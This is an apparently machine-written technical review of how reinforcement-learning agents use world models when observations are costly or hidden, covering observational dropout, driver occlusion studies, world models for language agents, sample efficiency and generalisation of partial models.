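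In two harder tasks, the penalty was only 0.01 points per look. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice, it took 18.5 steps per episode and looked 10.5 times. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns action values without a model, took 14.0 steps and looked at every one. Looking 3.5 fewer times gains the agent at most 0.035 points. If every episode reached the goal, arriving 4.5 steps later would lose it more, cutting the discounted reward from about 0.25 to 0.16. In a taxi task, the agent looked 2.7 fewer times, which gained 0.027 points, but took about half a step longer, and each step loses 1 point. That half-step difference may be chance, but with such a small penalty, skipping looks was hardly worthwhile.

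Bellinger and colleagues also found that when moves can go wrong, an agent that trusts its model too early loses track of its position and credits its rewards to the wrong states. In a slippery version of Frozen Lake, they had to raise the starting bonus for looking from a typical 0.1 to 10, and the agent began to look less only after about 1,000 episodes.

*Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023) uses no world model. Its multi-step agent chooses an action and how many times to repeat it, and looks only after the last repeat. It receives the task's reward only on steps where it looks, because it can't know the reward without measuring the outcome, and it gets a bonus on the other steps. In cart-pole balancing, the reward is 1 and the bonus is 1.1. The paper compares this agent with one that decides at every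 step whether to look. When that agent doesn't look, it acts on its last real observation, flagged as old.

| Task | Multi-step agent: steps with a look | Rival: steps with a look |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balancing | 44% | 73% |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) | 69% | 49% |
| Lunar lander | 39% | 75% |

The multi-step agent also controlled all three systems better, including the acrobot, where it looked more often. Its best cart-pole policy repeated each push three times, well within the 12 steps that an agent without a model could go between observations in the earlier calculation for a half-metre pole.

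When the agents looked is more informative than how often. In Pong, both agents looked less while the ball was moving away from their paddle. But the rival often stopped looking entirely once it expected to win the point, and it generally lost the point when it was wrong.

An earlier agent used far fewer observations. Léon and Denoyer (2016), in *Options Discovery with Budgeted Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the agent's reward each time it requested an observation. Between requests, a recurrent network produced actions from its memory, so the agent could carry out a varied sequence without observing its surroundings. They also tested the agent with a 25 per cent chance of each action being replaced by a random one.

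| Task | Actions that fail | Steps with a look | Reward | Reward when always looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balancing | none | 6% | 199.7 | 200 |
| Cart-pole balancing | 25% | 26% | 181.6 | 196.0 |
| Maze of nine rooms | none | 36% | −7.4 | −3.3 |
| Maze of nine rooms | 25% | 61% | −16.3 | −14.9 |
| Lunar lander | none | 16% | 221.2 | 227.3 |
| Lunar lander | 25% | 7% | 91.6 | 109.3 |

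The agent looked more often in the unreliable cart-pole and maze, as expected from the corridor example, but less often in the unreliable lander, where its reward also fell well short. The 6 per cent figure isn't comparable with the 2019 swing-up results, because this task involves only balancing.

In another maze, the agent could always see the squares around it and could accept a penalty to get the next move from a route planner that had the whole map. Partway through training, it asked for this advice at crossroads and bends. By the end, it asked only at crossroads. The advice is useless at a bend, where the surrounding walls already show which way to go.

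### Drivers who couldn't see the road

Psychologists studied the same problem in drivers half a century earlier. Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues (1967), in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving*, assumed that drivers attend to the road only intermittently. Between looks, a driver becomes less certain of the car's position and of what else is on the road, and looks again when the uncertainty passes a threshold.

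To test this, they controlled what drivers could see. In Improbable Research's *Interview with Distracted-Driving Pioneer Senders* (2011), Senders recalls sandblasting the visor of a motorcycle helmet so that it let in light but no detail. A timer raised the visor for between a quarter of a second and about a second. *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations* (de Winter, Saffarian and Senders, 2022) describes the highway runs. In some, Senders's team imposed blind intervals of 1 to 9 seconds and measured how fast drivers were willing to go. In others, the team set the speed, from 22 to 60 miles an hour, and drivers chose how long to go without seeing. The team also ran tests on a racetrack with sharp curves, and judged the model a fair approximation of how people drove.

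*A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand in Driving* (Kujala, Kircher and Ahlström, 2021) covers 57 studies of this kind. Drivers chose shorter blind periods at higher speeds, in narrower lanes and in sharper curves. When researchers blocked the view permanently, drivers on a straight road stayed within a strip about five metres wide for almost 8 seconds. Drivers who choose when to look usually keep a margin, and in one study they looked again after about 40 per cent of the time it would have taken them to leave the lane. Experienced drivers were better at keeping their lane while they couldn't see.

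Experience may help drivers because it improves their predictions. But Chen and Milgram (2023), in *Testing Senders’ Visual Occlusion Model*, note that researchers had often assumed that people predict while they can't see, and had seldom tested it. Similarly, an agent that acts well on few observations may not be predicting between them.

De Winter and colleagues also ran a simulator experiment that shows how much the timing of a blind interval matters. Twelve people followed a car at 60 miles an hour, and their screens went blank when the car ahead braked. They had to wait for the picture to return before braking. With a gap of 13.4 metres and hard braking by the car ahead, a blank of 0.4 seconds raised the collision rate from 30 to 67 per cent. The brake lights were off in both cases. When the car ahead braked more gently, with the same gap and a blank of 2 seconds, drivers made up for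 the delay by braking harder. It is therefore hard to judge safety from the length of a blind interval, or from the average share of time spent looking, without knowing what happens during the interval.

### When the observation is the problem

Observational dropout treats every real observation as correct and replaces the model's output with it, which is a mistake if the sensor is faulty. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) lets a driving agent reject its sensor input and use its model's prediction instead.

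For an agent with one sensor, their method measures how badly the world model reconstructs the incoming image. If the error is more than five standard deviations above its average under normal conditions, the agent ignores the image and acts on the state its model predicted. When a later image passes the test, the agent resets its internal state to fit that image, much like resynchronisation. With several sensors, the method instead measures *surprise*, the divergence between the state the model predicted and the state it infers after seeing the new input. The agent keeps the set of sensors that produces the least surprise.

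In a simulated four-lane driving task, the one-sensor method scored highest under every type of image corruption tested, including glare and blocked areas of the picture. It also raised the average score of Cosmos, a large video-generating model, from 0.755 to 0.810 on a video-quality benchmark when 75 per cent of the input frames were corrupted.

In these tests, the surprising input was nearly always wrong because the researchers had corrupted it, but real events can also be surprising. If one camera shows a car skidding and the model predicts no skid, choosing the least surprising sensors favours those that miss the skid. The one-sensor test has less of this problem because it ignores the recent past. It flags images unlike those in the training data, so it should accept an image of an ordinary-looking car in an unexpected place.

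### Predicting that nothing changes

When an agent has no usable observation, it can use its model's prediction or assume that nothing has changed since the last observation. *When Should a World Model Move?* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that chooses between the two.

Even a good model's prediction can be less accurate than assuming no change. Suppose a cart stays put with probability 0.4 and moves one unit left or right with probability 0.3 each. A model with these exact probabilities correctly predicts that the cart is likely to move. But if the agent has to pick one position, guessing "no change" gives an average error of 0.6, while guessing "one unit right" gives 1.0. Xu and colleagues prove that "no change" minimizes average error whenever neither direction has a probability above one half.

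The gate sorts situations into groups and measures, on data set aside for this purpose, how much better the model predicts in each group than an assumption of no change. It subtracts a safety margin, which shrinks as the data grow, and uses the model only in groups where the result is still positive. The tests compared the gate with a rule that accepts predictions below a tuned level of uncertainty, using recorded movements of three simulated robots and predictions 1 to 20 steps ahead.

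| Steps ahead | Error of "no change" | Error with the gate | Error with the tuned uncertainty rule | How often the gate used the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.481 | 0.073 | 0.016 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.793 | 0.077 | 0.046 | 86% |
| 10 | 1.401 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 100% |
| 20 | 1.919 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 100% |

The uncertainty rule did better at short range because its tuning led it to accept every prediction, and the model was better than "no change" in nearly every group. Little changes within one step, so the model's advantage there is too small to exceed the safety margin. Caution helped in a different test, on monthly business and economic series. Always using a simple seasonal forecast gave an error of 0.621, worse than the 0.599 for "no change", while the gate, which used the forecast for 14 per cent of the series, reached 0.588.

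The gate doesn't decide when the agent should look at the world. Its better predictions also didn't lead to better action in the one small test of this, which used a four-room maze. The gate cut prediction error by a third compared with always predicting "no change", but agents using either method reached the goal in 2 of 30 episodes.

### Acting on a guess while the real observation is on its way

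Some agents have to wait each time they look at the world. A language model that works in a computer terminal writes a command, waits for the output and then writes the next command. In the experiments in *ObsSpec* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026), agents spent 47 per cent of their time waiting. In their method, a small world model with 0.6 billion weights guesses the output while the command runs.

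1. The agent issues a command. The computer starts running it, and the world model starts predicting its output.
2. If the prediction is ready first, the agent begins writing its next command on the basis of the guess. If the real output is ready first, the system cancels the prediction.
3. When the real output arrives, the system compares the two. If they match exactly, the agent keeps what it has written.
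4. If they differ at all, the system discards that work, and the agent starts again from the real output.

The agent never runs a command based on a guessed output, and wrong guesses never enter the training data. Of 47,762 attempts, 66.4 per cent matched the real output, 30.5 per cent were wrong, and in 3.1 per cent the command finished first. A finished guess took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 1.7 for a command. The model did well on commands that normally print nothing, such as making a folder (97 per cent), and on displaying files (80 per cent), whose contents had often appeared earlier. It almost never guessed the output of the command that prints the date and time. The method cut total running time by 9.3 per cent for an agent with 8 billion weights and by 14.2 per cent for one with 32 billion.

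An agent issues different commands as it learns, so Montgomery and colleagues keep training the world model on the real outputs, using an ordinary forward-predictive loss. When they stopped training a copy of the model after 100 policy training steps, its match rate was 4.8 percentage points lower than that of the continuously trained model at step 200 and 9.1 points lower at step 500.

On mathematics problems, where agents call tools less often and wait less, the method saved no time. Trying eight guesses at once made things worse, because the extra work slowed the other agents sharing the same hardware.

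Exact matching is much stricter than the agent's decisions need. If the guess and the real output differ only in a file's timestamp, the next command would probably be the same, but the system still discards the guess. Under value equivalence, such an error would be harmless. The strict rule protects the training data, and a mistake wastes only some computing time. The rule also means the method saves no observations, since every real output still arrives.

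### Random looks or chosen ones?

None of these experiments compares random and chosen looks on the same task with the same number of looks, so the evidence for either is indirect.

For acting, chosen looks should usually be better than random ones, since the agent can save them for moments when the answer would change what it does. The corridor robot does three times better with one chosen look than with random ones. But an agent can only choose well if it can tell when its prediction might be wrong. The Pong player that stopped looking was confident and mistaken, and a driver glancing at the speedometer has no warning that the car ahead is about to brake. Random looks don't depend on the agent's own estimate, so they will sometimes reveal something it would not have chosen to check. Limiting how long the agent can go without looking is a simple safeguard. The multi-step agent has such a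 limit because it must look after its last repeat, and it avoided the long blind stretches that hurt the agent it was compared with.

Random looks put more pressure on the model to improve than looks the agent chooses. Under observational dropout, the agent can't look whenever it needs to, so a model that fails between looks lowers the score, and training favours a better one. An agent that can look whenever its model is poor has less need to improve it. If the penalty for looking is small, the agent will look all the time and learn no model, just as at a peek probability of 100 per cent. If the penalty is too large, it may never look, as Bellinger and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper. The penalty therefore needs tuning, as the peek probability does.

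Letting an agent choose when to look can also cut off the data that would correct its model. The 2020 agent updates its counts only when it looks, so if it stopped looking, it would never detect a change in the environment. During training, however, it chooses at random on one step in ten, and half of those choices include a look, so random choices still show it the real state on about 5 per cent of steps.

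Cart-pole swing-up would be a good task for comparing random looks with chosen ones. One group of agents would train with real observations at a random 10 per cent of time steps. Another would choose when to look and lose some reward each time, with the penalty set so that they look equally often on average. The second group would need an extra input showing how long ago the last real observation was, which the policies of Freeman and colleagues lacked. If blind stretches are dangerous because the pole is unstable, these agents should look mostly while the pole is upright and rely on the model during the swing. Training new policies inside both sets of models would then show whether forcing agents to act blind produces a model that is more useful for training other policies.

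## Does learning less of the world save experience?

Learning less of the world may save experience, but nobody has shown this for observational dropout. In theory, a simpler model should take less experience to learn. Observational dropout reduces how often an agent observes the world during an episode, but Freeman and colleagues trained their agents on hundreds of thousands or millions of episodes. Recent experiments with language agents show that a world model can reduce the real experience an agent needs, but also that agents can improve a great deal from practising predictions that are wrong.

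### Fewer looks or fewer episodes

Sample efficiency is measured by the number of steps an agent takes in the real environment, including those it takes without observing. Needing fewer observations saves money when observations are expensive, as with a doctor's tests. When actions are expensive, as with a robot that can crash or wear out, only taking fewer steps helps.

Observing less often can even increase the number of steps a learner needs. A forward-predictive loss needs a real observation before the action and another after it. At a peek probability of 10 per cent, both are real on only 1 step in 100, so a learner limited to real observations would need about a hundred times as many steps to collect the same number of transitions. The optimiser that Freeman and colleagues used avoids this problem because it learns only from each episode's total reward.

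In cart-pole swing-up, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, so the training program needs both at every step, even when it hides them from the policy. On a physical cart, the sensors would have to run throughout training, and the agent could skip most readings only afterwards. Bellinger and colleagues' 2023 multi-step agent avoids this because it receives the task's reward only when it takes a measurement.

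The total number of observations used in training may not fall either. An agent that sees one step in ten saves observations overall only if it needs less than ten times as many episodes as an agent that sees every step. Freeman and colleagues trained all their cart-pole agents for 10,000 generations and do not report how quickly each one reached a given score. They expected hidden observations to make training harder, which suggests that their agents needed more episodes. Their speculation about saving experience was about future models.

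### Years of practice or seconds

Freeman and colleagues used 61 million episodes for cart-pole, which would amount to about 19 years of practice even if each episode lasted only ten seconds. For the grid world, they used 128,000 episodes of 10 to 100 steps each, or between 1.3 and 12.8 million steps in total.

Other methods have learned cart-pole swing-up from far less experience. PILCO did so on a physical cart with 17.5 seconds of experience, collected in "only a handful of trials", according to *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) compares PILCO in simulation with Black-DROPS, a related method that also learns a predictive model. For a model-free comparison, *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) describes a tuned version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation),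 a widely used algorithm that improves the policy in small, limited steps.

| Method | Real or simulated experience needed for swing-up |
|---|---|
| PILCO, physical cart | 17.5 seconds |
| PILCO, simulated cart | about 16 seconds (4 episodes) |
| Black-DROPS, simulated cart | about 20 seconds (5 episodes) |
| PPO, simulated cart | 16.5 to 25 hours |
| Observational dropout, simulated cart | about 19 years, at ten seconds an episode |

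The carts, rewards and step lengths differ. Freeman and colleagues' figure is also a fixed budget, so their agents may have solved the task much earlier. But if each episode again lasts ten seconds, one of their generations (6,144 episodes) takes 17 hours, about as long as PPO needed for the whole task.

Population-based search alone does not explain the gap, because Black-DROPS also searches for its policy with an evolution strategy. It tests its candidate policies inside the learned model, whereas Freeman and colleagues tested every candidate in the environment. Their world model supplied observations during those trials.

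The figures of a few seconds of experience are also less reliable than they look. *Model-based Policy Search for Partially Measurable Systems* (2021) reports tests on a simulated cart with noisy measurements. After five trials, PILCO had learned the swing-up in only 42 per cent of runs and Black-DROPS in 86 per cent. A newer method, MC-PILCO, did better than both in every trial. Black-DROPS also needed more data when its developers left out the model's uncertainty.

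PILCO and Black-DROPS save experience even though their models are trained to predict every number in the state. But when the state has only four numbers, a partial model has little to leave out. It should help more when the observation is an image or a page of text.

### Why a simpler model could be quicker to learn

Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, give a theoretical argument for learning less. They describe an environment made of many smaller parts that all respond to the same action. The reward in the $n$-th part is at most $1/n$, so later parts matter less and less. A learner that tries to identify the whole environment spends time on all of them, although the first few may be enough for good behaviour.

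The amount of experience saved depends on how concentrated the reward is. With 1,000 parts and a maximum reward of $1/n$ in the $n$th, the first 100 parts hold 69 per cent of the largest possible total. If the maximum fell as $1/n^2$ instead, the first ten would hold 94 per cent.

Arumugam and Van Roy's algorithm starts from posterior sampling, in which the agent keeps a probability for each environment it might be in. Before each episode, the agent draws one of these environments at random and works out the best policy for it. It then follows that policy and updates the probabilities. They add a step before planning, in which the agent simplifies the drawn environment, discarding as much information as possible while keeping the error in the agent's values below a chosen limit. They base this step on rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how few bits can describe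 something to a given accuracy.

The result is a limit on *regret*, the total reward the agent loses over all its episodes by not following the best policy from the start, averaged over the environments it considered possible:

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\Gamma K R} + 2K(H+1)\sqrt{D}.$$

- $K$ is the number of episodes and $H$ is the number of steps in each. Every reward lies between 0 and 1.
- $D$ is the error the agent accepts. For each state and action, one compares the best reward obtainable from there in the real environment and in the simplified one. $D$ limits the average of the largest squared difference.
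- $R$ is the least information about the real environment that a model with error $D$ must contain, given what the agent believes at the start.
- $\Gamma$ is an upper limit on the *information ratio*, which is the squared loss of reward expected in an episode divided by the information the episode provides. The loss here is relative to the best policy for the simplified environment. If $\Gamma$ is small, an agent that does badly at least learns a lot from it.

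Suppose $\Gamma = 1$, $K = 1{,}000$, $H = 9$ and $D = 0.000001$, so the simplified model's value estimates are typically off by about 0.001 at worst. If this model needs $R = 100$ units of information, the limit is $\sqrt{100{,}000} + 20$, or about 336. If the full model needs $R = 10{,}000$ and has no error, the limit is $\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000}$, or about 3,162. No agent can lose more than 9 points per episode, or 9,000 in total.

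The advantage doesn't last, because the loss from the simplification never goes away. The table divides each limit by the number of episodes.

| Episodes | Limit on average loss per episode, simplified model | Same, full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 3.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.052 | 0.32 |
| 20 million | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 100 million | 0.021 | 0.010 |

The simplified model needs about 16,000 episodes to guarantee an average loss of at most 0.1 points, while the full model needs a million. Past about 20 million episodes, the full model has the better guarantee.

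These are upper limits, so they don't prove that the agent with the simplified model learns faster. The values of $R$ are also invented, and the saving depends entirely on how much smaller $R$ is for the simplified model. Arumugam and Van Roy assume that a fixed $\Gamma$ exists and leave the proof to future work. By comparison with earlier results, they suggest $\Gamma$ could be about $H^2$, which is 81 here. The limits for 1,000 episodes would then be about 2,900 for the simplified model and 28,000 for the full one. The second limit is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 9,000.

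The guarantee also depends on what the simplified model has to preserve. Arumugam and Van Roy also analyse a version that measures error by value equivalence, so the model has to be nearly right about many policies instead of only the best one. For environments with finitely many states, their guarantee for this version is weaker. With 10,000 states and 100 steps per episode, it allows about ten times as much regret, ignoring constants and logarithms. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) consider the reverse problem in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*. If an agent can take in only $R$ units of information, the theory identifies the best model it can aim for.

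Observational dropout doesn't meet the conditions of this theory. Arumugam and Van Roy's agent learns from every state, action and reward in an episode, and it tracks its uncertainty. Freeman and colleagues' optimiser receives only the total reward for each episode, so it learns much less from each one. A simpler model may require less information, but an agent that gathers it slowly can still need very many episodes.

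### Language agents that compare predicted outcomes

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, measured how much real interaction a world model saves. They trained a language model with four billion weights on two text games. In ALFWorld, the agent does household jobs such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet, and in ScienceWorld it does elementary science tasks. Its only reward is 1 for finishing a task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise.

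Their method, WM-PPO, adds a world model to PPO. PPO already trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the chance of success from the current situation. At each step, WM-PPO works as follows.

1. The policy proposes four actions and carries out the first.
2. The world model predicts the text that would follow each different action.
3. The critic estimates the chance of success after each predicted text.
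4. Training makes the action with the best estimate more likely, and moves the critic's estimate for the current situation towards the average over the four proposals.

The critic's comparisons are often unreliable, so the program checks them against real outcomes. It returns to random points in earlier episodes, tries a different action and plays to the end. It gives a comparison more weight if recent comparisons with a similar margin correctly predicted which action did better. The world model learns from the real next observations with an ordinary forward-predictive loss, and the finished policy does not use it to act.

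On ALFWorld, WM-PPO succeeded in 87.5 per cent of test games after 102,000 real steps, compared with 63.5 per cent for PPO after 105,000. On ScienceWorld, it reached 52.9 per cent after 128,000 steps, against 39.3 per cent for PPO after 113,000. The step counts exclude an initial training phase that all the agents shared.

They also leave out the steps the program replays to return to an earlier point. Replaying is easy in a text game, but on a physical robot it would count as experience. With these steps included, WM-PPO uses about as much interaction as a version of PPO that plays 256 episodes per round instead of 160. That version scored 83.1 per cent on ALFWorld and 43.8 per cent on ScienceWorld, so WM-PPO's advantage falls from 24 points to about 4 on ALFWorld and from 14 to 9 on ScienceWorld. WM-PPO also used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as ordinary PPO.

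Two refinements of PPO also saved steps on ALFWorld without a world model. They passed 80 per cent success after about 63,000 steps, compared with 69,000 to 97,000 for WM-PPO. But on the harder ScienceWorld, training with one of them broke down, and the other finished at 25 per cent.

### How accurate did the predictions have to be?

Gao and colleagues tested where the gain came from by changing one part of the method at a time.

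| What the agent learned from, besides ordinary PPO | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Extra branches from earlier points, no comparison of actions | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Comparisons from directly learned action values, without a world model | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| Comparisons from a world model frozen at the start | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| Comparisons from a world model that kept learning | 88.4% | 47.2% |
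| The same, plus the extra target for the critic (full WM-PPO) | 87.5% | 52.9% |

On ALFWorld, the agent with a continually updated world model beat PPO by 25 points, and the agent with only extra branches beat it by 15. The agent that learned action values directly did nearly as well as the one with predictions, and its scores varied between runs by 9 points on ALFWorld and 5 on ScienceWorld. The case for predicting text over estimating values directly is therefore modest.

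On ScienceWorld, however, the frozen model's predictions became less accurate as the policy changed and reached new situations. Late in training, the critic's most confident comparisons agreed with real outcomes 53 to 64 per cent of the time with the frozen model, compared with 88 to 93 per cent with a model that kept learning. The frozen model was tested in only one run per game.

In a separate experiment on ALFWorld, Gao and colleagues kept the policy fixed and used the comparisons only to choose among its proposed actions. For this test, they trained a world model on a larger set of transitions, including the results of actions the policy had not chosen.

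| How the agent chose among four proposed actions | Success |
|---|---|
| Most frequent proposal | 56.9% |
| Critic's estimate, text predicted by an untrained language model | 61.7% |
| Critic's estimate, text predicted by the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic's estimate, real next observation | 70.4% |

The trained world model gave 70 per cent of the benefit of real observations. It exactly predicted 99.7 per cent of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26 per cent of those that revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

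The missing content did matter, because success fell to 59.1 per cent when Gao and colleagues removed newly revealed objects from the real observations. But a model that fails to reproduce the contents of a drawer can still give a useful estimate of whether the wanted object is inside, which matters more for choosing an action than an exact list. Given one drawer that contained the object and one that didn't, the trained model gave the right drawer the higher probability about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the untrained model.

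### When wrong targets work almost as well

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* examines a different kind of training, in which the acting network itself practises predicting the next observation. A language model with seven billion weights trained on 20,000 recorded ALFWorld transitions. For each one, it wrote some reasoning and a prediction, and received a reward of 1 if the prediction was similar enough to a target text and 0 otherwise. It then played the game.

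One group of agents trained on the true next observations, and a second trained on real observations from unrelated transitions. A third received rewards decided by a coin flip.

| Training | Success in a single attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| True targets | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% |
| Mismatched targets | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% |
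| Coin-flip rewards | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% |

The agents with mismatched targets predicted worse than the untrained model but kept 89 per cent of the gain in single-attempt success. The coin-flip agents kept 73 per cent. The 2.75-point advantage of true targets is only slightly larger than the 2.1-point variation that the original method's developers found between their own runs.

All these agents played with the list of permitted actions in their instructions. When the researchers removed the list, the order reversed, and agents trained on mismatched targets succeeded in 14.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 9.0 per cent for agents trained on true targets.

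Part of the gain seems to come from producing executable actions and avoiding loops, neither of which requires correct predictions. The untrained model failed to produce an executable action on 63 per cent of its steps, compared with 14 to 20 per cent for the three trained groups. It also spent a quarter of its steps repeating the same cycle of observations and actions, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the trained agents. The experiment doesn't measure whether any group needs less interaction with the environment, because all three trained on the same recorded transitions.

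This result is compatible with WM-PPO's. The critic in WM-PPO reads the predictions, so a wrong prediction can favour the wrong action. The audited agents never used their practice predictions to choose an action, so wrong content could do little direct harm. Gao and colleagues also tested a method that adds a prediction loss to the policy's training. It reached 85.4 per cent on ALFWorld but only 35.6 per cent on ScienceWorld, slightly below ordinary PPO. The audit makes it hard to credit even the ALFWorld gain to better knowledge of the world without a control that uses mismatched targets.

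Under observational dropout, the policy acts on the predictions, so the relevant ones have to be good enough. But neither study of language agents varied how much of the world the model had to learn. WM-PPO would be a good setting in which to compare a world model that learns to predict the full text with one that learns to predict only whether the action worked and whether the wanted object is in view. If the agent reached 80 per cent success in fewer real steps with the second model, learning less would have saved experience.

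## Does a partial model carry over to new tasks?

A partial model carries over to a new task when that task depends on dynamics the model already covers. A model learned for one task can therefore leave out a great deal and still help with similar tasks, but an agent that has to reach many different goals needs a nearly complete one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the second point. If an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct its environment's dynamics.

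### What can be new about a task

| What changes | Example | What the old model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | the pole starts at an unfamiliar angle | accuracy around the new starting point |
| Irrelevant detail | the background changes colour | nothing, if it ignores the background |
| Reward or goal | the car has to stop at a line on a straight road | accuracy on the way to the new goal |
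| Dynamics | a key no longer opens the door | correction, because part of it is now wrong |
| Many goals at once | the agent has to follow any instruction | accuracy almost everywhere |

A reviewer of the 2019 paper by Freeman and colleagues suggested training an agent to drive forwards and testing it on driving backwards. The reviewer wrote that a model trained to predict the next state could presumably handle the new goal, but that a model learned through observational dropout is "inherently tied to the training task".

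They replied with an argument but no experiment. They wrote that such models are "bad" at generalising in the sense that they learn only the dynamics relevant to the current task, as in the grid world, where the model covered only some directions of movement. But the models can also be "good" at it, they wrote, because the same dynamics may be relevant in an unseen task, such as balancing a pole from a new starting angle. They added that it was hard to be more precise because the answer depends on the dynamics in question. The reviewer kept the original score and still wanted a fuller analysis.

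In the driving example, whether the old model carries over depends on the new task. If the car turns round and drives the track the other way, the road still moves down the image, so the old model might do well. If the car reverses, the road moves up the image, which the model has never had to predict. A forward-predictive model would probably fail here too if its data came only from forward driving. Stopping at a line on a straight road shows the difference between the two kinds of model more clearly, because ordinary driving data contain the forward motion that this task requires, but the 2019 model tended not to capture it.

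### When leaving things out helps

If a model ignores irrelevant details, changes in them can't affect its predictions. *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning* (Alver and Precup, 2023) defines a partial model as one that covers only some features of the state. A partial model is *minimal* if it covers only the features an agent needs to plan as well as it could with the real environment.

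In their example, a squirrel must cross a grid 16 cells wide to reach a nut while a hawk patrols overhead at five times its speed. The squirrel can shelter under bushes. A minimal model contains the squirrel's position, the hawk's position and the hawk's direction, and leaves out the clouds, wind and weather, so it has $16 \times 16 \times 2 = 512$ states. Adding a weather feature with two settings doubles the number of states, which quadruples the computation for one sweep of standard planning and doubles the samples needed for a given accuracy. In their experiments, plans were worse when the model lacked a relevant feature, and also when it had extra features and data were scarce.

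Alver and Precup chose the features by hand in that example. In a second set of experiments, neural networks had to find them. The agent had to reach a green square in one room while coloured balls moved about in another room that it never needed to enter. They compared three agents:

- The *regular* agent learned its internal features from both its value estimates and its world model.
- The second agent learned its features from value estimates alone.
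- The third did the same, but trained with balls of four different colours.

All three agents did well with blue balls, which they had seen in training. When Alver and Precup removed the balls, the regular agent failed completely, although the task had become no harder. The second agent did better, and the third did better still. The pattern was the same with red or grey balls and with boxes. When the agents had to fetch a key before going to the green square, the third adapted fastest and the regular agent did not adapt at all. The third agent also stayed close to the best possible performance when it planned up to 80 steps ahead, while the regular agent got worse as it planned further.

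The comparison between the first two agents is cleaner because they trained on the same data. The third agent's advantage may come mostly from having seen four colours, and Alver and Precup did not report results for a regular agent trained on all four. They also acknowledge that their two training rules are heuristics and that they did not test agents on a sequence of different tasks.

### When the new task needs what was left out

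MuZero trains its model to predict only rewards, values and actions, so it is a good test of how well a task-focused model handles new tasks. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* distinguishes *procedural* generalisation, where the layout or appearance changes but the rules and rewards stay much the same, from *task* generalisation, where the reward changes.

The researchers tested the first kind on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. After training on 500 levels of each game, MuZero scored 0.50 on new levels, on a scale from 0 (lowest possible) to 1 (highest possible). A similar agent without a model scored 0.36. Adding a loss for reconstructing images raised MuZero's score to 0.57, and two other prediction losses raised it to 0.63 and 0.64. The extra losses barely helped when the agent trained on only ten levels.

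They also trained a separate network to turn MuZero's latent states back into images. In a chase game, the network could recover the character's position from the current latent state but not reliably from the state predicted five steps ahead. MuZero's predictions had therefore lost some information that mattered for the game. The researchers suggest that even the task's own dynamics may be hard to learn from reward alone in complex environments.

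This result seems to conflict with that of Alver and Precup, who also used Procgen games and found that agents generalised better when the model's loss did not shape their features. The two studies used different agents, losses and training levels, so it is unclear which difference matters.

The researchers tested task generalisation on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agents trained on ten tasks and then attempted new ones.

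| Success rate | Agent without a model | MuZero | MuZero with image reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New jobs, no practice | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| New jobs, after 10 million steps of practice | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |

MuZero did better than the agent without a model but still failed at most new tasks. One of the paper's explanations is that the agent first has to discover what the new task rewards, which is information that a more complete model of the arm can't supply. This fits the results better than another of the paper's explanations, that MuZero's model concentrates on features that matter for the training tasks. If that were the reason, image reconstruction should have helped on the new tasks without practice, and it didn't.

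MuZero's model is also less accurate for unfamiliar policies, as He and colleagues found, and a new reward usually calls for a very different policy. The policy network would not help, because it would steer the search towards the old goal. He and colleagues expect that losses that make the model predict more, such as image reconstruction, might generalise better when data are scarce, but they leave that test to future work.

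### When the dynamics change

Changed dynamics are a problem for full models as well as partial ones. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained three agents (Dreamer, PPO and WorldCloner) in small grid worlds and then changed a rule without warning. Dreamer learns a model that reconstructs its full observations, and PPO is model-free. WorldCloner, which Balloch developed, learns explicit rules and uses them to detect a change and to simulate the new world for practice.

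| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | Dreamer adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted equally fast; PPO did not regain the top score |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless, opening a shortcut | WorldCloner adapted before PPO; Dreamer never found the shortcut |

The first two changes make the old behaviour fail, so the agent soon gathers data about the new rule. After the third, the old route still works, and an agent that avoids lava never finds out that the lava has become safe. Dreamer's model probably kept predicting death by lava long after the change. In separate tests by Balloch, some exploration methods found the shortcut and others never did, so exploration matters here as well as the model. The results for the three agents are averages of only three runs.

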